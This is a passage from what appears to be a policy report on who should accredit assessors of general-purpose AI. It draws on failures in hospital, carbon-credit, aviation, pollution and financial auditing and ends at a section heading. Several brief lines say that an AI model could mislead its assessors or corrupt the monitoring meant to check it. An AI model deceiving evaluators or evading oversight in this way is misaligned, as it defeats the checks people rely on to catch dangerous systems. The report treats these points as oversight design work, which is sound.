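The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in a 2004 report on patient safety in hospitals. Between 2000 and 2002, state inspectors visited 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited and found serious deficiencies in 157 of them. The Joint Commission had found no such deficiencies in 123 of the 157, or 78%. In all, it missed 69% of the serious deficiencies.

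CMS summarises these comparisons in a "disparity rate", the share of all revisited hospitals where the private inspectors missed a serious problem altogether. The same figures give a disparity rate of 123 / 500, or about 25%, which sounds much better than 78%, but the rate depends on how common serious problems are. If only 5% of hospitals had one, inspectors who missed every case would have a disparity rate of 5%. An accreditor of AI assessors should therefore report how many of the known dangerous faults each assessor found, not only how often its overall verdict was right.

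The state inspectors' findings may have been wrong in some cases, and hospitals can change in 60 days. But these effects would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

CMS could do little about the results at the time, because Congress had written the Joint Commission's special status into the original Medicare law. The GAO asked Congress to give CMS the same authority over the Joint Commission's hospital programme as it had over other accreditors, and Congress ended the special status in 2008. The Joint Commission has since had to apply to CMS for approval like its competitors.

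Accreditors' incentives are also a concern. The Joint Commission inspects hospitals, and an affiliate sells them advice on how to pass. The Commission maintains a barrier between the two businesses, but the group still earns money from both. In 2024 CMS proposed limits on accreditors' paid consulting for the facilities they inspect. Nobody appears to have shown that consulting income caused inspectors to overlook particular faults.

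The evidence on patient outcomes is slightly more favourable. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by state agencies. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Readmission rates were lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% against 23.2%). Death rates after surgery were the same, and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

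The study was observational, so better hospitals may have preferred private accreditation. It also compared two kinds of inspection, so it can't show what would happen without inspection. Still, it found no evidence that patients fared worse in hospitals inspected by a paid private organisation, even though such inspectors had missed many violations.

### A UN board that suspended the market leaders

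The Clean Development Mechanism, set up by the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, gave credits to developers who cut emissions through projects such as wind farms in poorer countries. Companies and governments in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own emissions targets. The developers chose and paid private verifiers to check the projects. A UN body, the Executive Board, accredited the verifiers.

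In November 2008 the Board suspended Det Norske Veritas (DNV), the largest verifier, after a spot check at its offices found problems with its internal reviews and the qualifications of staff on some projects. It suspended another leading firm, SGS, in September 2009 for similar reasons, and the German company TÜV SÜD in March 2010. DNV and SGS each corrected the problems and regained accreditation in about three months.

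The Board was in a stronger position than UKAS. Projects needed an accredited verifier to earn credits, so a suspended firm immediately lost that business. The Board also reviewed individual projects before registering them and could reject those a verifier had approved, which gave it continual evidence of each firm's work. Most of its income came from a charge on credits, so it didn't rely on verifiers' fees. The charge gave it an incentive to issue more credits, but it still acted against firms that handled many of the projects.

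Suspension seems to have worked well against missing records and unqualified staff. It was less useful against the scheme's main problem, which was judging whether a project would have gone ahead without the credits. If it would have, the credits represented no real cut in emissions. A 2016 study for the European Commission, led by the German Öko-Institut, estimated that 85% of the projects it covered were unlikely to have produced additional cuts of the size claimed.

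Verifiers could never observe what would have happened if a project had received no credits, just as an AI assessor can't observe a disaster that hasn't happened. The Board could enforce good procedure, but the most important question remained largely unanswered. Of the five cases, this is probably the closest to assessing future risks.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check some of their own company's designs on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, these employees worked in a unit that the company managed and the FAA supervised. Because they were Boeing employees rather than outside assessors, the case is an extreme example of assessors depending on the company they examine.

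Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about this change.

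The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess it independently, and that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers. Delegation can make such a shortage worse. When the company does most of the detailed work, the regulator's engineers get less practice, and the regulator may then have to delegate even more.

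In Boeing's own 2016 survey of the employees who did this work, 39% said they perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to figures published by a US House of Representatives committee. The figures don't establish that pressure affected the decisions on the new software, but they were a warning two years before the first crash. An accreditor could run a similar confidential survey of AI evaluators every year at little cost.

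A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and allows penalties for managers who interfere with their work. It also gave the FAA money to hire specialists. The FAA still delegates work to manufacturers' engineers because it could not replace all of them.

### Was the cause capability or incentive?

| Case | Who oversaw whom | What the overseer did | Main cause | What changed |
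|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenfell Tower | UKAS oversaw the BBA and BRE | Rarely watched tests and trusted self-reports | Capability and discipline; limited powers | New UKAS contract terms; licensing planned |
| PIP implants | German authorities oversaw TÜV Rheinland | Applied rules that asked for little | Weak standard; client-pays incentives | Joint assessments, then a backlog |
| US hospitals | CMS oversaw the Joint Commission | Detected missed deficiencies but could not act | Lack of legal power; possible conflicts over consulting | Special status ended in 2008 |
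| Carbon projects | UN Executive Board oversaw verifiers | Suspended leading firms | Success on procedure; limited ability to judge real effects | Firms corrected their procedures |
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA oversaw Boeing's own certification staff | Missed the importance of a software change | Lost expertise and pressure on staff | FAA approval of individuals; penalties for interference |

Money clearly influenced some of the assessors, especially the BBA. The evidence that it influenced the overseers is weaker. UKAS took fees from the organisations it accredited, but CMS and the FAA, both government agencies, also had serious failures. An accreditor for AI could therefore have an ideal source of funding and still perform badly if it lacked experts or legal powers, or didn't routinely make its own checks.

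The overseers did best when they had evidence not selected by the assessors. CMS had repeat inspections, and the UN Board had project reviews and spot checks. UKAS depended much more on what the BBA and BRE chose to record. However, good evidence was not enough for CMS until Congress let it act on its findings.

### How representative are these cases?

Failures are much better documented than successes. A fire that an accreditor helped to prevent doesn't lead to a public inquiry, and when an assessor improves after a critical visit, there is little record of it outside the accreditor's confidential files. These five cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often accreditors fail.

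Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry could concentrate on a handful of certificates and tests, whereas UKAS's reports on BRE covered many other activities. The Inquiry acknowledged that the weaknesses had to be read in that context. But some of its criticisms are hard to explain as hindsight, because UKAS missed a schedule it had set itself.

The bias may also make accreditors look better than they are. Without the fire, few people would have known that UKAS had watched only one BS 8414 test in years, and other accreditors may have similar gaps that no disaster has exposed. The hospital figures are least affected by either bias, because CMS did not choose its sample in response to patient deaths. They are also among the worst in the group, which is a reason not to assume that ordinary accreditation is much better than the famous failures.

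### Differences that matter for AI

Some of the problems accreditors face in other industries are easier to solve in AI. A fire test destroys the wall being tested, so an accreditor that wasn't there has to rely on reports and photographs. An AI evaluation can leave a complete log of every run, and the developer can keep the same version of the model for a second team to test. There are also few enough AI evaluators that an accreditor could examine a large share of their work each year, if developers gave it access.

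The speed at which AI changes makes other problems worse. UKAS did not assess the BBA's cladding work for seven years, but the products and test methods changed slowly enough that a visit in the fourth or fifth year would still have been useful. The same delay would do far more harm with AI models, and so would slow reform after a scandal. Britain's licensing scheme and Europe's new device rules have each taken most of a decade or longer.

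Visible harm also exposed some of these failures. Ruptured implants led investigators to PIP, and the two crashes led them to Boeing's software. Investigators would have no such lead for an AI risk that has not yet caused harm.

Several of the cases involved deception. Celotex concealed boards in a test wall, PIP lied about its gel, and two Boeing pilots misled the FAA. In AI, both the developer and the model could mislead an assessor. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, but they think the highest, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer, is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Until it is, an accreditor would have to ask assessors how they confirmed the information they received, as UKAS should have done about the wall in BRE's test hall.

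## Which rules on payment and oversight make assessment more honest?

All the evidence comes from fields other than AI. The best is from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers and the state regulator changed how auditors got work, how they earned their fees and who checked their reports. Studies of factory audits and of the US audit regulator add weaker evidence.

### The Gujarat experiment

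Gujarat has required yearly audits of highly polluting factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking all the readings properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking them.

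Regulators, auditors and factories in Gujarat all agreed that audit reports were unreliable, even though the state already had rules against dishonest auditing. The Board recertified each audit team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

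The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 of them kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
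- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings in the same range when the colleges re-checked | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

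Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new one. So the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the Board's penalties. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Similarly, honest reports on AI models would probably change developers' behaviour mainly where a regulator or customer acts on them.

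The new system cost about $1,300 per factory and had estimated benefits of $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment can't show which rules make assessment more honest, because every factory under the new system got all the changes together. The sample was too small to test each change separately. We therefore can't assume that an AI scheme that copied only the central fund would get the same results.

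The changes probably depended on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-checks. If auditors were paid more but not re-checked, they could keep the extra money and continue to invent readings. Random assignment at the old price would leave them without enough money to do the work. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

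Accuracy pay started in the second year, which provides some separate evidence for it. At the start of that year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Nobody randomised the timing, so something else may have contributed.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the Board approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012, and brought the changes into force in January 2015. 3ie does not list pay for accuracy among the changes.

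### Experience, familiarity and who pays

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits that checked whether nearly 6,000 suppliers followed codes of conduct. According to a later summary by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), audit teams reported fewer violations if they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or were all male. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

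These are correlations, and the researchers had no re-checks to show how many violations each factory actually had. A returning team might find fewer violations because the supplier had fixed the problems. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from those whose customers pay. But the payment result fits the Gujarat experiment, and the repeat-visit result is a reason to rotate team members periodically.

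An accreditor could require AI assessors to include at least one person new to the developer in every evaluation, and could follow the same rule when it examines the assessors. Replacing the whole team each year would be wasteful because it takes time to learn a developer's systems. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues think assignments longer than a year may work better for financial auditors.

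### What happened when a regulator inspected the auditors

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), set up after the collapse of Enron, inspects audit firms, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of each firm's audits, read the working papers and report deficiencies.

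Some governments used to bar PCAOB inspectors from their countries, which allowed researchers to compare auditors who could expect an inspection with auditors who couldn't. In a 2016 study in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Phillip Lamoreaux examined foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors who could be inspected gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

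A 2017 study by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox addressed whether additional warnings are accurate. After PCAOB inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, its auditors issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts did contain misstatements. Audit fees also rose. Both studies are observational, but they suggest that regular inspection can improve audits even when the client still pays the auditor.

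Inspections work less well if the firm knows what the inspectors will look at. After doing badly in earlier inspections, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine between 2015 and 2017. Senior staff then had colleagues review and revise the working papers for some of those audits. According to the SEC, some of the information came from a PCAOB employee who was looking for a job at KPMG. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating in internal training exams.

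An accreditor of AI assessors could make such a leak less useful. When an evaluation ends, the assessor could send the accreditor a *hash* of the complete file, a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone edits it afterwards. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, so sending it wouldn't expose the developer's secrets. Months later, the accreditor would choose files at random and check them against their hashes. An assessor could still falsify a file before sending the hash, but it wouldn't know which files the accreditor would check.

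### Who wants a common fund?

A common fund would collect money from developers, governments or both, and use it to pay assessors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that she favours this because it would avoid the mistakes of bond ratings. A study that Duflo and colleagues cite supports the comparison. It looked at companies rated both by an agency that issuers paid and by one that investors paid, and found a larger gap between the two ratings when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

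Anthropic (2026) also supports the idea in its policy framework. It asks governments to grow the field of independent evaluators through public money or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. It lists a "common industry fund" among several further safeguards that the government could add. Anthropic would itself be evaluated, and endorsing a fund in a policy paper does not commit it to anything. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more AI audits, but they do not recommend a payment method because there is so little evidence on which works best.

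A fund could be expensive for small companies. A government could avoid this by charging only the largest, for example those that meet Anthropic's proposed threshold for regulation. That threshold covers developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Deciding who distributes the money is harder. If developers controlled the fund, assessors would have to please them as a group instead of one at a time. A voluntary fund would have a similar weakness, since a developer could stop contributing after a harsh report. A compulsory levy with independent managers would avoid both problems, but the managers could still favour well-known assessors over newcomers with unusual methods.

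### Political control of a levy

The PCAOB gets most of its funding from a levy on listed companies and on brokers and dealers. Because the audit firms it inspects do not pay this levy, it can criticise them without losing income. However, the SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget every year.

The SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the PCAOB, 9.4% less than the year before, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The accounting support fee fell by 18.4%, to $306 million, and the PCAOB chair's pay fell by 52%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" and that a smaller budget did not make the PCAOB's mission less important.

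*PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the PCAOB has proposed a further budget cut, which would leave its budget 12% lower than in 2025 and still needs the SEC's approval. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

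Some of these changes may be sensible savings. The SEC has also set up its own group to pursue misconduct by auditors, so some oversight may be moving there. But the case shows that a levy can protect an overseer from the firms it examines but not from a government that wants lighter regulation. A law could reduce this risk for an AI accreditor by fixing its budget for five years at a time and requiring the government to publish its reasons for any cut.

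### A levy in numbers

Suppose an accreditor has the 23 staff and 12 assessors estimated earlier, and spends £3.6 million a year on staff, computing and test models. If the assessors cover this with equal fees, each pays £300,000. Suppose also that examining each assessor costs £100,000 and the remaining £2.4 million is fixed. If the accreditor turns one assessor away, it loses £300,000 in fees and saves only £100,000 in work, so it is £200,000 worse off.

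Suppose a levy replaces the fees. Three developers have annual AI revenues of £20 billion, £12 billion and £4 billion. At a rate of 0.01% of revenue, they pay £2 million, £1.2 million and £400,000, which again comes to £3.6 million. The table compares the old fees with two ways of passing this money to the accreditor.

| | Fees from assessors | Fixed grant from the levy | Grant plus payment per examination |
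|---|---|---|---|
| Income with 12 assessors | £3.6m | £3.6m | £3.6m |
| Income with 11 assessors | £3.3m | £3.6m | £3.5m |
| Cost with 11 assessors | £3.5m | £3.5m | £3.5m |
| Effect of turning one away | £200,000 loss | £100,000 gain | None |

A fixed grant removes the reward for leniency but creates a small reward for having fewer assessors to examine. The accreditor might then reject good applicants or neglect new ones. In the last column, the fund pays a fixed £2.4 million plus £100,000 for each completed examination, whatever the result, so the decision to pass or fail an assessor has no effect on the accreditor's finances. In the earlier model of leniency, even the £19,000 expected loss from a prospective risk would now be enough to favour strictness.

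The arrangement would need protection against unnecessary examinations, such as a yearly limit on how many the fund pays for. It would also remain vulnerable to budget cuts. A cut as large as the one to the PCAOB's levy in 2026 would reduce the accreditor's funding by about £660,000, roughly the cost of four staff.

Paying the assessors from the same levy would cost more. If the three developers needed 20 assessments a year between them, at £500,000 each, the fund would need another £10 million, and the rate would rise to about 0.04% of revenue. That is still a small charge, and paying the assessors this way would matter more than paying the accreditor this way, because the assessors examine the models.

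### Payment by insurers

An insurer that covers a developer for harm from its models loses money if it underestimates the risk, so Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural employers of auditors. American fire insurers set a precedent in the 1890s when they supported the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring was causing fires they had to pay for.

Those insurers could learn from many past fires, but insurers have no claims data for AI risks that haven't yet materialized, and they may exclude risks they can't estimate. Some have already asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related harm, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly.

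Insurers also limit how much they will pay. Suppose a policy covers up to £100 million, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that costs £10 billion. The insurer's expected payout is £100,000 a year, while the expected harm is £10 million a year. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to spend more than £100,000 a year on assessment, even if this removed the danger completely. Having insurers pay for assessment seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as leaks of personal data by a customer-service agent.

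Insurers could still help an accreditor. If they gave discounts to developers who used accredited assessors, they would have a financial reason to notice when accreditation stopped predicting fewer claims.

### Who picks the assessor?

In Gujarat, auditors were assigned to factories at random, so factories could not reward a lenient auditor with more work. Anthropic proposes a similar approach to address what it calls "evaluator shopping". Government agencies would rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and could assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.

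A regulator would have to draw from the assessors accredited for the risk in question, because an expert in cyberattacks can't do a virologist's work, whereas any trained auditor could sample waste water. If there were only two such assessors, a developer would have a good idea of whom it might get, though it still couldn't choose. The regulator would also have to rule on objections. It could let a developer refuse an assessor with a conflict of interest or poor security, but only for written reasons that an outsider reviews. Otherwise developers would use objections to choose assessors by elimination.

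A regulator could also pick an assessor for its particular strengths. This would match skills to risks better than a random draw among qualified assessors, but it would give officials more room for favouritism. A draw is easier to check if the list of eligible assessors is published.

Where a country has several accreditors, the regulator could assign one to each assessor, so that assessors can't shop for a lenient one. An accreditor could also choose at random which of its qualified staff examine each assessor. After the Grenfell fire, a former BBA employee led UKAS's review of the BBA. Random assignment would have made this less likely.

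### Limits on income and on changing jobs

Capping the share of an assessor's income that can come from one client makes it easier for the assessor to bear losing that client. But under a 15% cap, an assessor funded by developers would need at least seven of them as clients, and there may not be seven that need tests for a given severe risk. An assessor that specializes in that risk would then have to find other work or close. Gujarat limited how many factories a team could audit, and for how many years, but this did little to prevent false reports while factories chose and paid their auditors. It would be more practical to require AI assessors to disclose each client's share of their income, and to pay them from a common fund when one client's share is high.

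Cooling-off periods restrict people who move between an overseer and the organisations it checks. Anthropic suggests them, as do Brundage and colleagues. The KPMG case shows why they are useful, but also that they can come too late, because an employee may leak information while still hoping for a job. An accreditor would also need to require its staff to report job discussions with assessors or developers, and to take those staff off related work immediately.

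Waiting periods are fairer, and probably easier to enforce, if the accreditor pays people while they wait. If three specialists left each year and each received £145,000 for a year's wait, the accreditor would pay £435,000, or 12% of the £3.6 million budget above. A shorter wait would cost less and might suit junior staff who had seen few secrets.

### Liability and safe harbours

If courts make assessors pay for harm they negligently failed to prevent, assessors have a reason to be careful. The threat is weaker when cases take a long time. Courts were still deciding whether TÜV Rheinland was liable for PIP's breast implants more than ten years after the French regulator discovered the fraud. The threat is also weaker when the harm is much larger than the assessor's assets. Unlimited liability might also lead a small non-profit to stop testing for biological risks. A government could instead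 cap assessors' liability at a fixed amount and require them to carry enough insurance to cover it.

Brundage and colleagues want a *safe harbour* for people who audit or study AI safety in good faith, meaning protection from legal penalties if they follow established best practices. Without it, a researcher could face penalties for testing a model's safeguards if doing so breaks the developer's terms of use. The protection should not cover a tester who carelessly lets an agent break into a stranger's computers, so an accreditor's containment rules could help define who qualifies.

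Some people want to protect developers from lawsuits if they pass an audit. This would increase demand for audits, but it would also give developers a reason to look for the easiest one. Anthropic opposes this protection in its framework, which states that compliance with a federal regime should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. California's SB 813 is more moderate, since courts need not accept an audit as proof of care. An accreditor could record what an audit left out, so that courts do not give the audit too much weight.

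### Publishing results

When evaluators publish their work, people outside the contract can notice if it is poor. Anthropic proposes that evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report, restricting only confidential information. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge their quality.

Publication can also reveal suspicious patterns. Gujarat's auditors reported too many readings just below the legal limit, a pattern that would have been visible without re-checks. If developers publish the score at which they consider a model dangerous, an accreditor could look for assessors who report results just below that score unusually often. The accreditor would need dozens of results to distinguish this from chance, and should allow for developers who deliberately stop just below their own limits.

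The PCAOB's rules show the drawbacks of secrecy. It must keep its investigations confidential until it reaches a settlement or final decision. According to The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the SEC's chief accountant said that audit firms therefore try to "slow roll" cases so that disclosure comes years later. The PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a good reason to improve, but keeps their clients from learning which firms had problems.

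An accreditor could publish each assessor's proficiency test results, scope limits and any suspensions, while withholding details that would help an attacker. It should also publish its own record, including how many applicants it refused and how many planned visits it missed. A public schedule might have made it harder for UKAS to skip years of fire tests.

### Paying for accuracy

In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so the bonus did not raise the total cost. The bonus worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place within weeks.

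Nobody can do this for a disaster that might happen in ten years. The fund could hold back part of an assessor's fee until then, but an assessor whose approvals were wrong 2% of the time would still collect 98% of the money. Small assessors might also run out of cash while they waited.

Paying assessors for accuracy would give them only a weak incentive to be honest about rare events, even if the truth came out immediately. Suppose an assessor states the probability *q* that a model will cause a disaster, and pays a penalty of £100,000 × (*q* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this common formula, the Brier score, assessors minimise their average penalty by being honest. If the true probability is *p*, stating *q* instead adds £100,000 × (*q* − *p*)² to the average penalty.

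An assessor who believes the risk is 2% but reports 0% to please a developer therefore loses an extra £40. With a ten-year delay and the 10% discount rate used earlier, that is worth about £15 today. Other formulas set much larger penalties for overconfidence about rare events, but an assessor can't pay a penalty larger than its assets.

Planted test cases avoid the delay, and the accreditor can choose how often faults occur. If half the test models have a planted fault and an assessor can't tell which, reporting a 0% chance of a fault for every model loses the assessor £25,000 more per model than honestly reporting 50%. The fund could pay a bonus based on these results soon after the test.

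Planted cases would work best if assessors couldn't tell them from ordinary work. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman, in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Airports do this by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. With a developer's permission, an accreditor could add a few invented logs of dangerous behaviour to the thousands that an assessor reviews. The accreditor would have to reveal the invented logs before the assessor published anything, so that no developer was blamed for an invented failure.

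The bonus should remain a small part of assessors' pay, so that they still have a reason to look for dangers that no test covers. The fund would also have to deduct money for false alarms.

A government could test the accreditor in the same way. In 2009 the GAO reported on undercover tests of the boards that review the ethics of medical research. It submitted a study of a fictitious medical device to three boards, and one approved the study. It also registered an invented ethics board with the federal health department. An official could send an AI accreditor an application from an invented assessor, with a plausible manual, an unqualified virologist and a proficiency result that doesn't match its logs, and see how far the application gets.

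## Who should accredit the assessors of general-purpose AI?

No existing organisation has all the expertise, speed, independence, legal power and international acceptance that the job requires. National accreditors have international acceptance, and public AI institutes have much of the expertise. For the next few years, the best arrangement is probably for a national accreditor to check an assessor's impartiality and records while a public institute examines its technical skill. Most published proposals would instead create a new body or have governments license private companies.

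### Existing national accreditors

A government could ask its existing accreditor to do the work. UKAS, ANAB and their counterparts already have procedures and trained staff, and other countries recognise their decisions. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, told a California senator that the state should build on established accreditation instead of creating its own designation for auditors. After workshops in 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the White House budget office commission a study on which bodies should accredit AI certifiers.

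These accreditors know little about testing AI models, and UKAS took two years to accredit anyone even for audits of management systems. An accreditor can hire the expertise it lacks, as UKAS did when it contracted outside specialists. The standards that accreditors rely on are harder to fix. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts California consulted, and Jack Clark of Anthropic criticise these standards in *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since updated). They point out that ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set objectives such as fairness but lets the company decide what fairness means and how to measure it.

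Hadfield and Clark also consider ISO's process undemocratic. Most of the engineers on its committees work for companies that will use the standards, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark bought 14 AI standards for about $2,500, under a licence that forbade sharing them. They accept private standards where everyone shares the goal, as when the private Franklin Institute wrote safety standards in 1836 to stop steam boilers exploding on riverboats. People disagree much more about what makes an AI system fair, and probably about how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. A national accreditor could still check assessors if a public body wrote the technical criteria.

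### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want the oversight body to be a private non-profit, so that it could pay more than the civil service, but the government would have final approval of its standards. Several governments would appoint and remove its board members, so that no one country could control it. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The body could inspect an auditor by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

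Brundage and colleagues also propose credentials for individual auditors. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Organisations would earn accreditation through their certified staff and their quality controls. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work, which would help newcomers enter the field.

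The credentials would work alongside the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs below are very rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments in research.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
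| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; safety records; staff in several departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
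| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; sites, at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The rules for auditors become stricter at each level. At AAL-1, an auditor makes standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 calls for accreditation and cooling-off periods, and at AAL-3 someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. Governments would probably have to take part at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues think this level could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

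An accreditor could use the levels to define scopes, for example "biological risks, up to AAL-2". Customers would then know how deeply an assessor is qualified to look. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, less than the few weeks typical of even the lowest level. But the levels mainly reflect access, time and independence, so a high level doesn't guarantee a good test.

The main objection to an auditor of auditors is that none exists, and creating one with legal powers could take years. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and in the meantime they want donors, investors, insurers and AI companies to fund a watchdog. It would report at least quarterly on how many audits the field can handle and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Customers and insurers could then press developers to use better auditors. The watchdog would have to be careful about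 its own funding. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, the institute Brundage founded had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of leading AI companies.

### Boards and taskforces that set standards

Manheim and colleagues want their permanent audit standards board to cover developers' safety culture as well as their models, and to give a voice to people harmed by AI. They prefer one board with a clear mandate to many competing efforts. They note that differing national standards in medicine have caused duplicated work and done the most harm in poorer countries. They also warn that industry can capture the bodies that write the rules.

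A board that only writes standards would not replace an accreditor, because someone must still check whether assessors can apply those standards. The two could work together, with the accreditor adopting each revision as it appeared.

Paskov and colleagues propose an EU taskforce whose independent researchers would both maintain the standards for evaluating general-purpose models and approve outside evaluators. The taskforce would update the standards and review the evaluators about once a year, or sooner if experts raised a formal alert. It would also audit the evaluations themselves, including those by the AI Office.

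Paskov and colleagues suggest two bodies that could host the taskforce, both created by the AI Act. The Scientific Panel excludes people from industry, which would protect the taskforce's independence. The Advisory Forum admits them and has permanent seats for European standards bodies, which could help the taskforce's work reach ISO. In either case, the AI Office could act on the taskforce's findings, since it can demand safety measures, fine a developer or remove a model from the market. However, the taskforce would also check the work of the institution it advised, so it would need a protected budget.

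An EU code on disinformation offers a partial precedent. Under it, companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed in 2022 to fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted access to their data. Paskov and colleagues hoped the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice would similarly commit developers to support the taskforce. The final Code instead lets each developer decide whether an evaluator is qualified.

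Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the taskforce could fail by paying too little to attract experts, spending too long seeking consensus, or burdening evaluators with so many procedures that newcomers stay away. They suggest flexible hiring and freedom from inherited procedures as remedies. Their answer to the danger that standards create a false sense of security is weaker, because it would be hard to measure whether the standards work.

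### Licensed private verifiers

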